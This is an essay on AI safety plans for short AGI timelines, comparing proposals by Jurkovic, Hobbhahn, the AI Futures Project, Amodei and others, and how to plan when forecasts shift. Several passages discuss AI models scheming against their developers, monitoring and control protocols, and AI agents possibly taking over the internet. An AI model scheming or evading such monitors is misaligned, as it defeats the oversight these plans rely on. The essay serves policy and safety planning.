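Jurkovic expected people to do most AI research until the end of 2026, so their most urgent job was to find safe ways of handing it over to AI agents. From 2027, agents would do most of the research and people would mainly decide what the agents worked on. A company might give safety 0.1% of its computing power or 25%, for example. He therefore advised readers to get their ideas and themselves into the leading companies before the handover:

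- Apply directly to the few organizations with real influence, instead of spending a year building up credentials.
- Judge outside research partly by the chance that a company will use it.
- Stay eligible for a security clearance by avoiding debt, drugs and unnecessary foreign contacts.
- Concentrate on work that people must finish before AGI, because AGI can do the rest.

The advice about clearances came from Jurkovic's forecast for 2026. Jurkovic thought that by the end of that year agents would be doing coding tasks that take several days, and employees of AI companies would be "thoroughly freaked out." Jurkovic also expected the US government to lock down the companies late that year, with oversight "bordering on nationalization."

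He was roughly right about the technology and the employees. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the pace.

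With less than four weeks left in 2026, the US government has not settled on a policy. The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies and a voluntary window for reviewing new models, and Congress has several bills to consider. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists seven proposals. Most are more modest than a pause or deliberate pacing, and one would override state AI laws.

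Jurkovic also expected outside researchers to lose nearly all their influence once the government took charge. Instead, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal evidence.

The lack of a lockdown mainly deprived his plan of a likely source of protection against foreign hackers, which he had listed among the things humanity needed and didn't have. It didn't reduce the time available, since he had expected AI progress to continue at a similar pace under government control. He had also warned that if political will suddenly appeared and no good plan existed, people without the relevant expertise would write a poor one, which could still happen in 2027.

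The post offered little guidance in case AI came later. Jurkovic accepted that some projects would be worthwhile only if timelines were long, but thought people should value them less than they would if AGI were 20 years away. In February 2026 he moved his median forecast to the end of 2029 and still endorsed most of his advice. That is reasonable for advice such as looking after your health, but less so for advice to skip training that might take two years.

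### Hobbhahn's plan for a company in a hurry

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025, gave 2027 as the date for the first AI that could replace a top researcher at a leading company. He expected companies to have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He asked what he would tell a company that believed it would build AGI by 2027 and was willing to follow his plan as long as the delay was no more than three months.

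He wanted the company, at a minimum, to reach Security Level 4 or higher by the time its AI could replace a top researcher, and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, couldn't successfully scheme against it. The company could then use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the next model safe.

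Hobbhahn sorted his measures into two priority levels, which he called layers. He thought catastrophe very likely without the higher-priority measures:

- **Readable reasoning.** Companies should keep models that reason in text people can follow, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses five times as expensive.
- **Monitoring.** Each company should have a full team building automated monitors for its models' reasoning and actions.
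- **Control.** Researchers should assume that a model is scheming and find ways to get useful work from it without letting it do serious harm.
- **Understanding scheming.** Researchers could start by examining 100 million real model responses for signs of it.
- **Tests and security.** Companies need good tests of their monitoring and control methods, as well as strong physical and computer security.

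The lower-priority measures would still reduce the risk substantially. Hobbhahn assumed no major breakthroughs in interpretability or scalable oversight within two or three years, so these fields could only support the other defenses.

His plan has a useful fallback in case models stop reasoning in readable text. Monitoring is the main defense and control is the backup, but the two would switch roles if that happened. Britain's AI Security Institute has since found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, so companies may need that fallback.

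The plan leaves governments out, which is an obvious criticism. Hobbhahn assumed no major treaties and no large new laws in the United States or Britain, though he allowed that governments might make some voluntary commitments mandatory. This forecast has held up much better for 2026 than Jurkovic's lockdown, and it makes sense to have a plan that works if governments do very little.

But the plan depends on the US government. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the government and military protect the leading project from spies and hackers, and none of the technical measures he lists would bring that about. This is a serious gap because most estimates put AI companies at around SL2 or SL3, and they would probably need government help to defend against a major state.

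Hobbhahn acknowledged that a company unwilling to wait longer than three months may also refuse to pay several times as much for readable reasoning.

If transformative AI arrived in 2035, better monitoring and security would still be useful. But a field that had followed only this plan would have given up years of slower research that might have produced something better.

### Buying time with Plan A

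Hobbhahn's plan was meant to make the arrival of transformative AI in 2027 survivable. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, instead proposes delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal between the United States and China.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. Each government assumes that the other will cheat if it can, so the agreement has to work without trust. It starts with three steps:

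1. The two countries jointly control who gets new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They find the existing chips, using sales records and the fact that giant data centers are hard to hide. The team estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centers that both sides can inspect.

The two countries then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centers and have them work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. People keep control of ordinary policy.

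The plan limits how long it delays AI because the agreement would become less reliable over time. Arms control deals often collapse. China could use the missing 1.5% of chips to start its own intelligence explosion, though the team thinks this would take more than a decade. Better algorithms might eventually let people train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, and inspectors couldn't find every set of computers that size.

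This plan relies on governments more heavily than any other here. The team assumes that America makes wise decisions, but tries to portray every other country realistically. It thinks China would agree because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. After the summits of 2026, the assumption about America looks at least as doubtful as the one about China.

Plan A also gives up secrecy, a safeguard that other plans try to strengthen. According to its AI Futures Project summary, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would make it harder for a small group to seize power and remove the need to steal research methods. But if the deal collapsed after five years, every country would know how to build the best AI.

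The monitoring technology for the data centers would take one to two years to prepare, so if work began in December 2026, it would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028. That would be early enough if superintelligence arrives in 2030, but probably too late if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. Even if both governments wanted Plan A today, they would first need some other way to gain time.

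### The AI Futures Project's fallbacks

The group adjusted its plan to allow for this. The pause that Lifland called for on December 1 would give the United States time to negotiate Plan A or Plan S, the 2025 proposal for an international agreement to prevent premature superintelligence. If the talks failed, the United States would follow Plan B, under which it would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China and look for ways to slow China down.

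Plans A and S both need a treaty, but a small secret project would probably be a greater threat to Plan S. Inspected data centers would contain very capable AIs under Plan A, so a secret project would probably stay far behind them. Governments would allow much less development under Plan S, so the same project could become the most advanced in the world.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a coauthor of *AI 2040*, had described two further steps down. In Plan C, governments do little, and the leading company uses its lead over rivals to work on safety. In Plan D, the company mostly ignores the danger, and a few worried employees do what they can. Hobbhahn's imaginary company, with its three months to spare, falls somewhere between the two.

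Each plan after Plan A needs less cooperation from governments than the one before it but gives people less time. Plan A gains ten years, while Plan C gains only the leading company's lead over its competitors, which is a matter of months.

### Jurkovic's one-year plan

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), published eight days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, gave early 2028 as a possible median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thought that if the leading company then failed to solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe would often require a pause or very aggressive pacing within six to 12 months, which means between May and November 2027.

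Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people working on AI safety have projects that can't pay off by then. He wants them to choose one of three alternatives:

- persuading AI companies to pause or slow down without government involvement
- lobbying California for a law or executive order that imposes a pause or aggressive pacing
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if the next six months bring an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face

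He recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure AI progress, how much of the research is done by AI, and how companies divide their computing power. They should also investigate incidents and look for hidden abilities. Company staff should give these researchers as much access as they need. Some people should keep working on alignment and control in case no slowdown comes.

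In 2024 Jurkovic expected Washington to take over the companies. Two years later, he thinks lobbying it is worthwhile only after a serious incident.

California is more promising, but its laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after Jurkovic's deadline. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists the ways around this: an urgency clause (which needs a two-thirds vote), a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. A bill with an urgency clause introduced in December 2026 would take effect in about August or September 2027 if legislators moved as fast as they did with SB 53.

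Such a bill would barely meet the deadline even if everything went well. A new governor takes office in January 2027, and a federal task force has been challenging California's AI laws. Moses repeats Jurkovic's estimate that only about 15 full-time-equivalent staff work on AI safety legislation in the state. One more skilled lobbyist could therefore help substantially.

California Governor Gavin Newsom had already told state agencies in September to develop recommendations on kill switches, auditors working inside AI companies and mandatory independent checks. By November 20, the state had published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill to slow AI development. It would limit the share of computing power that companies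 use for AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

Hashim and colleagues think it is too early to give up on policy. Jurkovic would agree about California, so they disagree mainly about federal policy. ethanelasky thinks Congress might pass a bipartisan AI safety bill in its next session. The bill's text could still change a lot because most voters pay little attention to the issue and the parties haven't taken fixed positions on it.

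Some drafts of such a bill would have the government license independent evaluators. People involved in writing one draft showed ethanelasky language that might have disqualified METR and Apollo Research. Conditions under discussion included requiring evaluators to be for-profit companies and barring them from taking money from funders linked to AI companies. If safety advocates leave Washington, they may not notice a clause like this until it is law.

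Jurkovic's own plan is another reason to keep some people there. After a serious incident, advocates would need a draft bill and politicians who already knew and trusted them, and they couldn't write the bill or earn that trust in a week. A small federal team preparing for such an incident would cost little and make his third option much more realistic.

If superintelligence comes in early 2028, moving most other advocates to companies and California seems right. But if it comes in 2032, they will have missed much of the first year of a new Congress. They could return in 2028, but other people might have written the law by then.

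### Amodei's slower race

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that Jurkovic wants people to persuade. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by the Hugging Face incident, and feared that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027.

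Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

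1. AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help because some kinds of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports.

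In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed principles for a law, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait, and the government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own models, and it delayed one pretraining run by six weeks.

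The AI Futures Project supports several of these ideas but estimates that they would gain little time. If companies applied a 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive about two months later, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) about 3.5 to 5 months later. These are medians of very uncertain estimates, but they are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. An agency would probably have to extend the wait a lot to gain that much time.

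Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need to reduce the risks. Amodei believes companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks reducing them that far will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China isn't nearly that long, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

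Critics also question whether Amodei should have so much influence over the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race for customers and investors is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slower race could help the leader stay ahead. This is a good reason to prefer laws and outside evaluators to promises between companies, and Amodei's second essay moves in that direction, though Anthropic's 14-day wait is still a rule it sets for itself.

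There is also little agreement on what pacing would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try it soon because the speed of progress will alarm them. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, policymakers will probably use a bad one.

### Limiting computing power for research

The AI Futures Project has tried to supply such methods. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested four, starting with the simplest:

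- **A temporary pause.** Companies could use all their computing power to serve customers but none to improve their models.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, companies would use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research. They would publish nearly everything that came out of the safety research, which would make it hard to disguise other work as safety.
- **A limit on the AI used for research.** Companies could automate research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
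- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger, and the government might require each company to keep the existential risk below 1% per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option in theory but the hardest to carry out. Their example limit of 1% a month would also be far too high for a long transition, because the risk would add up to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years.

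In November, two members of the group made a more specific proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Each company would record every job that runs on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, have an independent auditor check them, and then limit capabilities research to 15% of its computing power.

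In one of their examples, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and would have to cut that by more than three-quarters to meet the limit. It could use many of the freed chips to serve customers and earn more from its existing models, which makes a limit easier to accept than a full stop.

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that this would gain much more time than Anthropic's current measures:

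| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 or 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, perhaps slightly more |
| A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks for a SAR, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | 2 months for a SAR, 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI |
| A 15% limit from January 2027 | About a year before the intelligence explosion |

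Larsen and Dean say that even a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up Plan A or Plan S. Suppose the intelligence explosion would otherwise begin in September 2027, and the limit delays it until September 2028. If engineers start on Plan A's monitoring technology in January 2027, they would finish between January 2028 and January 2029. The plan works only if engineers finish the technology and diplomats finish the deal in less than about 20 months.

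Sorting the jobs is the hardest part. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define capabilities research precisely, and much safety research also makes models more useful. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any of the details. But the audits they propose would be useful for almost any form of pacing, because without them a company could break the rules using chips it hadn't reported.

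An American limit might also let China catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that America's real advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, so it could speed up again if it had to. This argument holds only if the United States keeps China from getting enough advanced chips. China might also pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

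### Keeping Plan C available

Alexander's *Against SURA* (October 2026) discusses what to do if Plan A never happens. As Mowshowitz notes, Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. But he objects to making "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) the main or only strategy, because that leaves no fallback if the campaign fails.

His fallback, a late pause by the careful companies, is a version of Plan C. They would release their most powerful AI just before less careful rivals could overtake them. Decker sides with Alexander because he also thinks safety depends on having a lead.

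Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C is almost the same in practice as openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race, because in both cases people who see themselves as the good guys build dangerous technology as fast as they can, to gain time for good deeds before the bad guys catch up.

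Plan C differs from an ordinary race in that the leaders are supposed to stop near the end and work on alignment. But outsiders can't check that intention in advance, and until the leaders stop, the two strategies look the same. To keep Plan C available, the careful companies also have to keep advancing AI, which leaves less time for every other safeguard.

Stopping at the last moment would also be difficult. Experts already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatically faster progress. In a takeoff lasting only months, a company that recognized the right moment three months late might never get to use its lead.

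Mowshowitz starts with the moral objection that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. Irving thinks Alexander attacks an unusually weak version of a unilateral pause, in which a company dismisses its researchers and never restarts. A conditional pause could leave Plan C available. If the careful companies were seven months ahead and paused for two months to see whether others would follow, they would still have five months for a pause near the end. The two lost months would be a large sacrifice if nobody followed, but Alexander's argument doesn't show that it would be too large.

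### What each plan gives up

The treaty is usually the first thing that planners drop or postpone when time gets short. In the plans from late 2026 it survives mainly as something to negotiate after a pause or a limit on research has gained enough time. National laws come next, at least for Jurkovic. The planners mostly keep measures that companies can adopt within a year, such as monitoring, outside evaluators and limits on their own research. (Paul Christiano's proposal for a pause until companies can protect their algorithms fits this pattern too.)

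This makes sense if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but it means several plans could fail for the same reason. If the leaders of two or three companies refuse to slow down, there is no early pause, no research limit and no Plan C.

| Plan | Date it assumes | Role of governments | What it abandons or puts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* | AGI by the end of 2027 | The US locks down AI companies in late 2026 | Most work that would pay off only after AGI |
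| Hobbhahn's *What’s the short timeline plan?* | AI replaces top researchers in 2027 | The US protects the leading project | Treaties, major laws and any delay longer than three months |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal | The US and China run the whole plan | Secrecy in AI research, and superintelligence before 2040 |
| Jurkovic's one-year plan | Superintelligence in early 2028 | California acts, and Washington only after a major incident | Most federal and international policy work |
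| Amodei's pacing plan | Very damaging groups of AI agents as early as 2027 | Democracies set speed limits, then seek a wider agreement | A full pause |
| Larsen and Dean's research limit | An intelligence explosion soon after January 2027 | They negotiate Plan A or S during the extra year | Most computing power for capabilities research |
| Alexander's Plan C | No fixed date | Almost none | An early pause by the most careful companies |

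## Planning when the forecasts keep changing

Jurkovic's two plans assumed dates only a few months apart, the end of 2027 and early 2028. But for nine months between the two plans, he expected AI to arrive about two years later than that.

| When he wrote | Milestone | Median date | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AGI | End of 2027 | 3 years |
| February 2026 | AGI | End of 2029 | Nearly 4 years |
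| November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows development | Perhaps early 2028 | Just over a year |

Jurkovic had a reason for each change, but a series of reasonable changes can still ruin a plan. In a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in February, he wrote that his predictions for 2025 had been slightly too high and that AI had affected the real world less than he expected. In November, he cited METR's study of Anthropic.

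Suppose an organization that trains AI safety researchers had followed his forecasts. In early 2025 it drops a two-year course because students would graduate with less than a year to spare. In February 2026, with nearly four years left, it starts the course again. By November the students are nine months in, and they will graduate in February 2028, around the median date for superintelligence. If the organization closes the course now, it will have paid to close it twice and produced no graduates.

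Forecast revisions can also cancel out. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland's past medians for AGI, which went from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2031 in April 2025 and back to 2035 by November 2025. Anyone who rescheduled everything to match would have reorganized twice and ended up with their original schedule.

Planners should expect forecasts to keep changing. Mowshowitz points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can dramatically change the forecast date. Good forecasts should also move both earlier and later, since a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it now.

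### When switching is worth the cost

When plans change, projects stop before they have produced anything, experienced staff leave, and partners become less willing to commit to the next plan. Some people also give up a project that would have done the most good in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse.

A simple example shows how much these costs should matter. The scores are invented and measure how much good each plan does.

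| Plan | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline plan | 10 | 1 |
| Long-timeline plan | 1 | 10 |
| Mixed plan | 6 | 6 |

If *p* is the chance that AI comes early, the short-timeline plan is worth 10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p* on average. The mixed plan is always worth 6. If switching itself lost no value, someone with the mixed plan should move to the short-timeline plan when 1 + 9*p* is greater than 6, which means *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

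Now suppose each switch reduces the payoff by 2. The planner should switch only if 1 + 9*p* − 2 is greater than 6, so *p* has to be above 7/9, or about 78%. When *p* is between 56% and 78%, the short-timeline plan has the higher expected payoff, but not by enough to justify switching to it.

A planner who ignored the penalty for switching plans could score badly even if the final plan turned out to be right. Suppose *p* rises to 70%, falls to 30% and rises to 70% again. The planner moves to the short-timeline plan, then the long one, then back to the short one, and loses 6 points in total. If AI comes early, the planner has the best plan but scores only 4, while keeping the mixed plan throughout would have scored 6.

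Refusing to switch can be just as harmful. Someone who has the long-timeline plan but thinks AI is 80% likely to come early can expect a score of 2.8 from keeping that plan, compared with 6.2 from moving to the short-timeline plan, even after subtracting the penalty for switching.

It can also be worth waiting for better evidence. Suppose *p* is 80% and a study due in three months will settle the question. A planner who keeps the mixed plan until then and switches once will score 8 whatever the study finds. A planner who switches now, and switches again if the study shows that AI will come late, will average 7.6. But this assumes that the delay does no harm. If it cuts the short-timeline plan's best score from 10 to 8, waiting averages only 6.4. Waiting does more harm as timelines shorten, because each month is a larger share of the time left.

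### Irreversible harm

The example so far treats a bad result as a low score. If the bad result is permanent, such as people losing control of AI, the answer changes completely. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how high *p* must be before someone with the mixed plan should move to the short-timeline plan.

| Assumption | Switch when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Original scores, with a switching cost of 2 | 78% |
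| The switching cost falls to 1 | 67% |
| Short-timeline work is still fairly useful if AI comes late, scoring 4 instead of 1 | 67% |
| The mixed plan fails to prevent a disaster if AI comes early, scoring −20 | 20% |
| The short-timeline plan does lasting damage if AI comes late, scoring −20 | 93% |

In November, Lifland and colleagues gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Whichever probability in that range planners accept, they should keep the mixed plan under the original scores, but leave it if it can't prevent a disaster. So in this example, whether the mixed plan would be enough matters more than which forecaster is right.

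Short-timeline plans can also do permanent harm, as in the last row. An article in Lawfare warned that if people believe superintelligence is only a few years away, national security officials can justify almost anything to build it first, including nationalizing AI companies and restricting foreign researchers. Such steps could be very hard to undo if the date turned out to be wrong. A government that left treaty talks because it thought there was no time to finish them might also find that the other side had lost interest when it came back.

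Planners can prepare for changing forecasts by making their plans easier to revise. For example, they could divide a two-year project into six-month pieces that are each useful alone, or hire people whose skills suit several projects. A government that cuts back its treaty work could keep a few diplomats on it, so that it wouldn't have to start from nothing if it expanded the work again.

### Credibility after a missed date

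Another risk of changing a public forecast is that people may stop listening. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, says he thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected some of this in 2027 because so many people had heard of *AI 2027*.

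In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that his median forecast was now around 2030. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticized the scenario from the start, responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt misled.

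Marcus wrote that AGI was definitely not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But Kokotajlo soon published a distribution that, by Ord's reading, still gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving in that term.

News reports added to the confusion. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom." The AI Futures Project complained that several other publications had compared its old most likely year with a new median, and that some had presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of two or three years. Comparing the newer median with 2027, the old most likely year, suggests a delay of nearly four years.

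Krishnan's reaction is the clearest sign that officials used the longer forecasts to dismiss the risk, but there is little evidence that those forecasts changed policy. The administration had already made up its mind. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That August, White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Lichtenberg's *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (2025).

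Sacks still held this position after the forecasts lengthened. In January 2026 he warned that America could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*), but there is no sign that he was responding to the new dates. The longer forecasts probably gave officials another argument for a position they already held.

A new AI model seems to have influenced officials more than any forecast. Platformer reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had made the administration reconsider (the columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic). If officials respond mostly to what AI can already do, a wrong date does forecasters less harm, but governments will also tend to start preparing late.

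Forecasters could limit the damage by giving the chance of arrival within a period that matters to their audience. A forecast of "28% by January 2029" is high enough to justify preparing, wouldn't be wrong if nothing happened by then, and is harder to turn into a headline.

### A portfolio for many dates

Ord thinks people should have broad timelines, which means taking seriously the whole range of dates that well-informed experts find credible. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was 2038, although he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He defines transformative AI as systems that are capable of taking over the world and have at least doubled the speed of scientific progress.

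This uncertainty is not a reason for a government to choose whichever date suits it. Ord compares the problem to a town near a volcano, where some experts think an eruption could come within a year and others think it will take ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But it should also start on the earthworks, because otherwise it will have wasted the time if the eruption comes late.

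Some decisions depend heavily on when transformative AI arrives. Ord gives the example of building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. The leading companies and governments could also be different by 2035, so plans for later dates shouldn't rely too much on today's.

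He would deal with this by having different people specialize in different dates. This also makes it easier to respond to new forecasts, because newcomers can change the balance. Suppose a funder supports 100 people, half of them on short-timeline work, and ten from each half leave during the year. If all 20 replacements go into short-timeline work, its share rises from 50% to 60%, and nobody has to abandon a project.

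Ord worries that people already working on AI risk are neglecting slow projects, such as founding an organization or starting a new research field. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi similarly criticizes plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. Ord thinks governments make the opposite and more serious mistake of paying too little attention to the possibility that AGI arrives early.

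In his Forethought essay, Ord uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact, to test the case for slow projects. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Someone who put that chance at 60% would expect it to keep only 40%. Even then, writing the book would be the better choice if, before accounting for this risk, it were worth more than two and a half times as much as the best quick project.

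This calculation only partly accounts for irreversible harm. If AI comes early, the book will be useless, and its author won't have been available to help prevent a disaster. Ord partly accepts this, agreeing that direct work on AI risk can be worth more now because it is more neglected.

A portfolio of projects also differs from a portfolio of shares, where gains on one company make up for losses on another. Only one arrival date will be right, and projects meant for 2040 can't make up for a disaster in 2027. If preventing that disaster took 70 of the funder's 100 people, assigning only 50 might achieve very little. Whoever manages the portfolio therefore has to check that the short-timeline part is large enough to work.

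### Plans that survive both early and late arrival

Mowshowitz sets a stricter test, requiring a plan to hold up whether AI arrives in 2027 or later. This test deals better with irreversible harm because a high average score can't make up for failing in one of the two cases.

Few single projects could pass this test. A doctorate that finishes in 2031 is no help in 2027, and a team set up to monitor one company's current models may have little to offer in 2035. But a portfolio containing both could pass, so it makes more sense to apply the test to all of a government's or funder's work together than to each project separately.

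Even then, Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would be good enough for superintelligence in 2027. If none exists, people could survive only by delaying superintelligence, so his test is partly an argument for pacing or pausing AI development.

### Actions that suit any date

Some campaigners for an indefinite pause think that planners focus far too much on timelines. In their view, the risk has been too high for years, and a good intervention shouldn't depend on whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2032. Someone who has to change course with every new forecast has probably chosen a fragile project.

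Ord's preferred policy also avoids relying on a date. He told Wiblin that he would rather have a moratorium on superintelligence than a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume automatically. Under a moratorium, superintelligence would stay banned until society decided there was a compelling case for going ahead. But computing power might still pile up during the ban, and many developers might wait just below the limit, ready to race if the ban ended.

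Policies like these protect well against irreversible harm if governments adopt them in time, but the best way to get them adopted depends on the date. With only months to work, Jurkovic turned to companies and California. Someone who expected AI in 2035 could spend years building support in Congress and negotiating with China. But a campaign that won a pause in 2031 would come too late if people lost control of AI in 2028.

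Campaigners can also use careful forecasts to show officials that the problem is urgent, which may persuade some of them, since most haven't spent years reading about AI. Campaigners could reasonably keep the same demand whenever the forecasts change, and use them mainly to choose whom to approach first.

### Reconsidering in 2028

In mid-2025, the writer Valentine suggested a different way to deal with repeated alarms in *Consider chilling out in 2028*: if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025, people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far.

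Valentine worries mainly about what long-lasting fear does to people. Alarm is useful in a burning house, where everyone has to get out at once, but if a house is sinking into quicksand over decades, staying frightened the whole time exhausts people without making them safer. Valentine thinks the AI risk community has been trying to scare people into action for about two decades, and that this has led to burnout and sometimes to dishonesty. The fear may never end if the predicted date keeps moving back.

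The first reply objected that 2028 was a strange date to choose. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so about 80% of the forecasts on record already implied that nothing terrible would happen by 2028.

An uneventful 2027 should lower someone's confidence in the worried forecasters more if the forecast timelines are shorter. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecasters are right. Dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving by January 2028 if they are right, and no chance if they are wrong. If it doesn't arrive, the person's confidence in the forecasters should fall only from 50% to 44%. With the shorter timelines of November 2026, the 20% might become 50%, and confidence would then fall to 33%. January 2028 is therefore a better date for a review than it was when Valentine chose it, but an uneventful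 2027 still couldn't show that the danger had passed.

A deliberate slowdown would make the result even harder to interpret. If companies limit their research in 2027 and superintelligence doesn't arrive, people will disagree about whether the limits worked or the danger was never real. Valentine foresaw a version of this problem, in which *AI 2027* changes events and so keeps its own prediction from coming true.

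Stopping work on safeguards after one uneventful year could also do irreversible harm, because AI might arrive in 2029. Valentine only asks people to reconsider, which is much safer. They could use the review to rest, move some effort to slower projects and check whether their methods are working.

The review would be more useful if people agreed now on what to measure, since "feels basically like today" is vague. By one measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude, the situation has already changed a lot since mid-2025. That share was about a quarter by August 2026. If it were much the same in January 2028 and nobody had deliberately slowed development, planners would have good reason to move some people back to long-timeline work.
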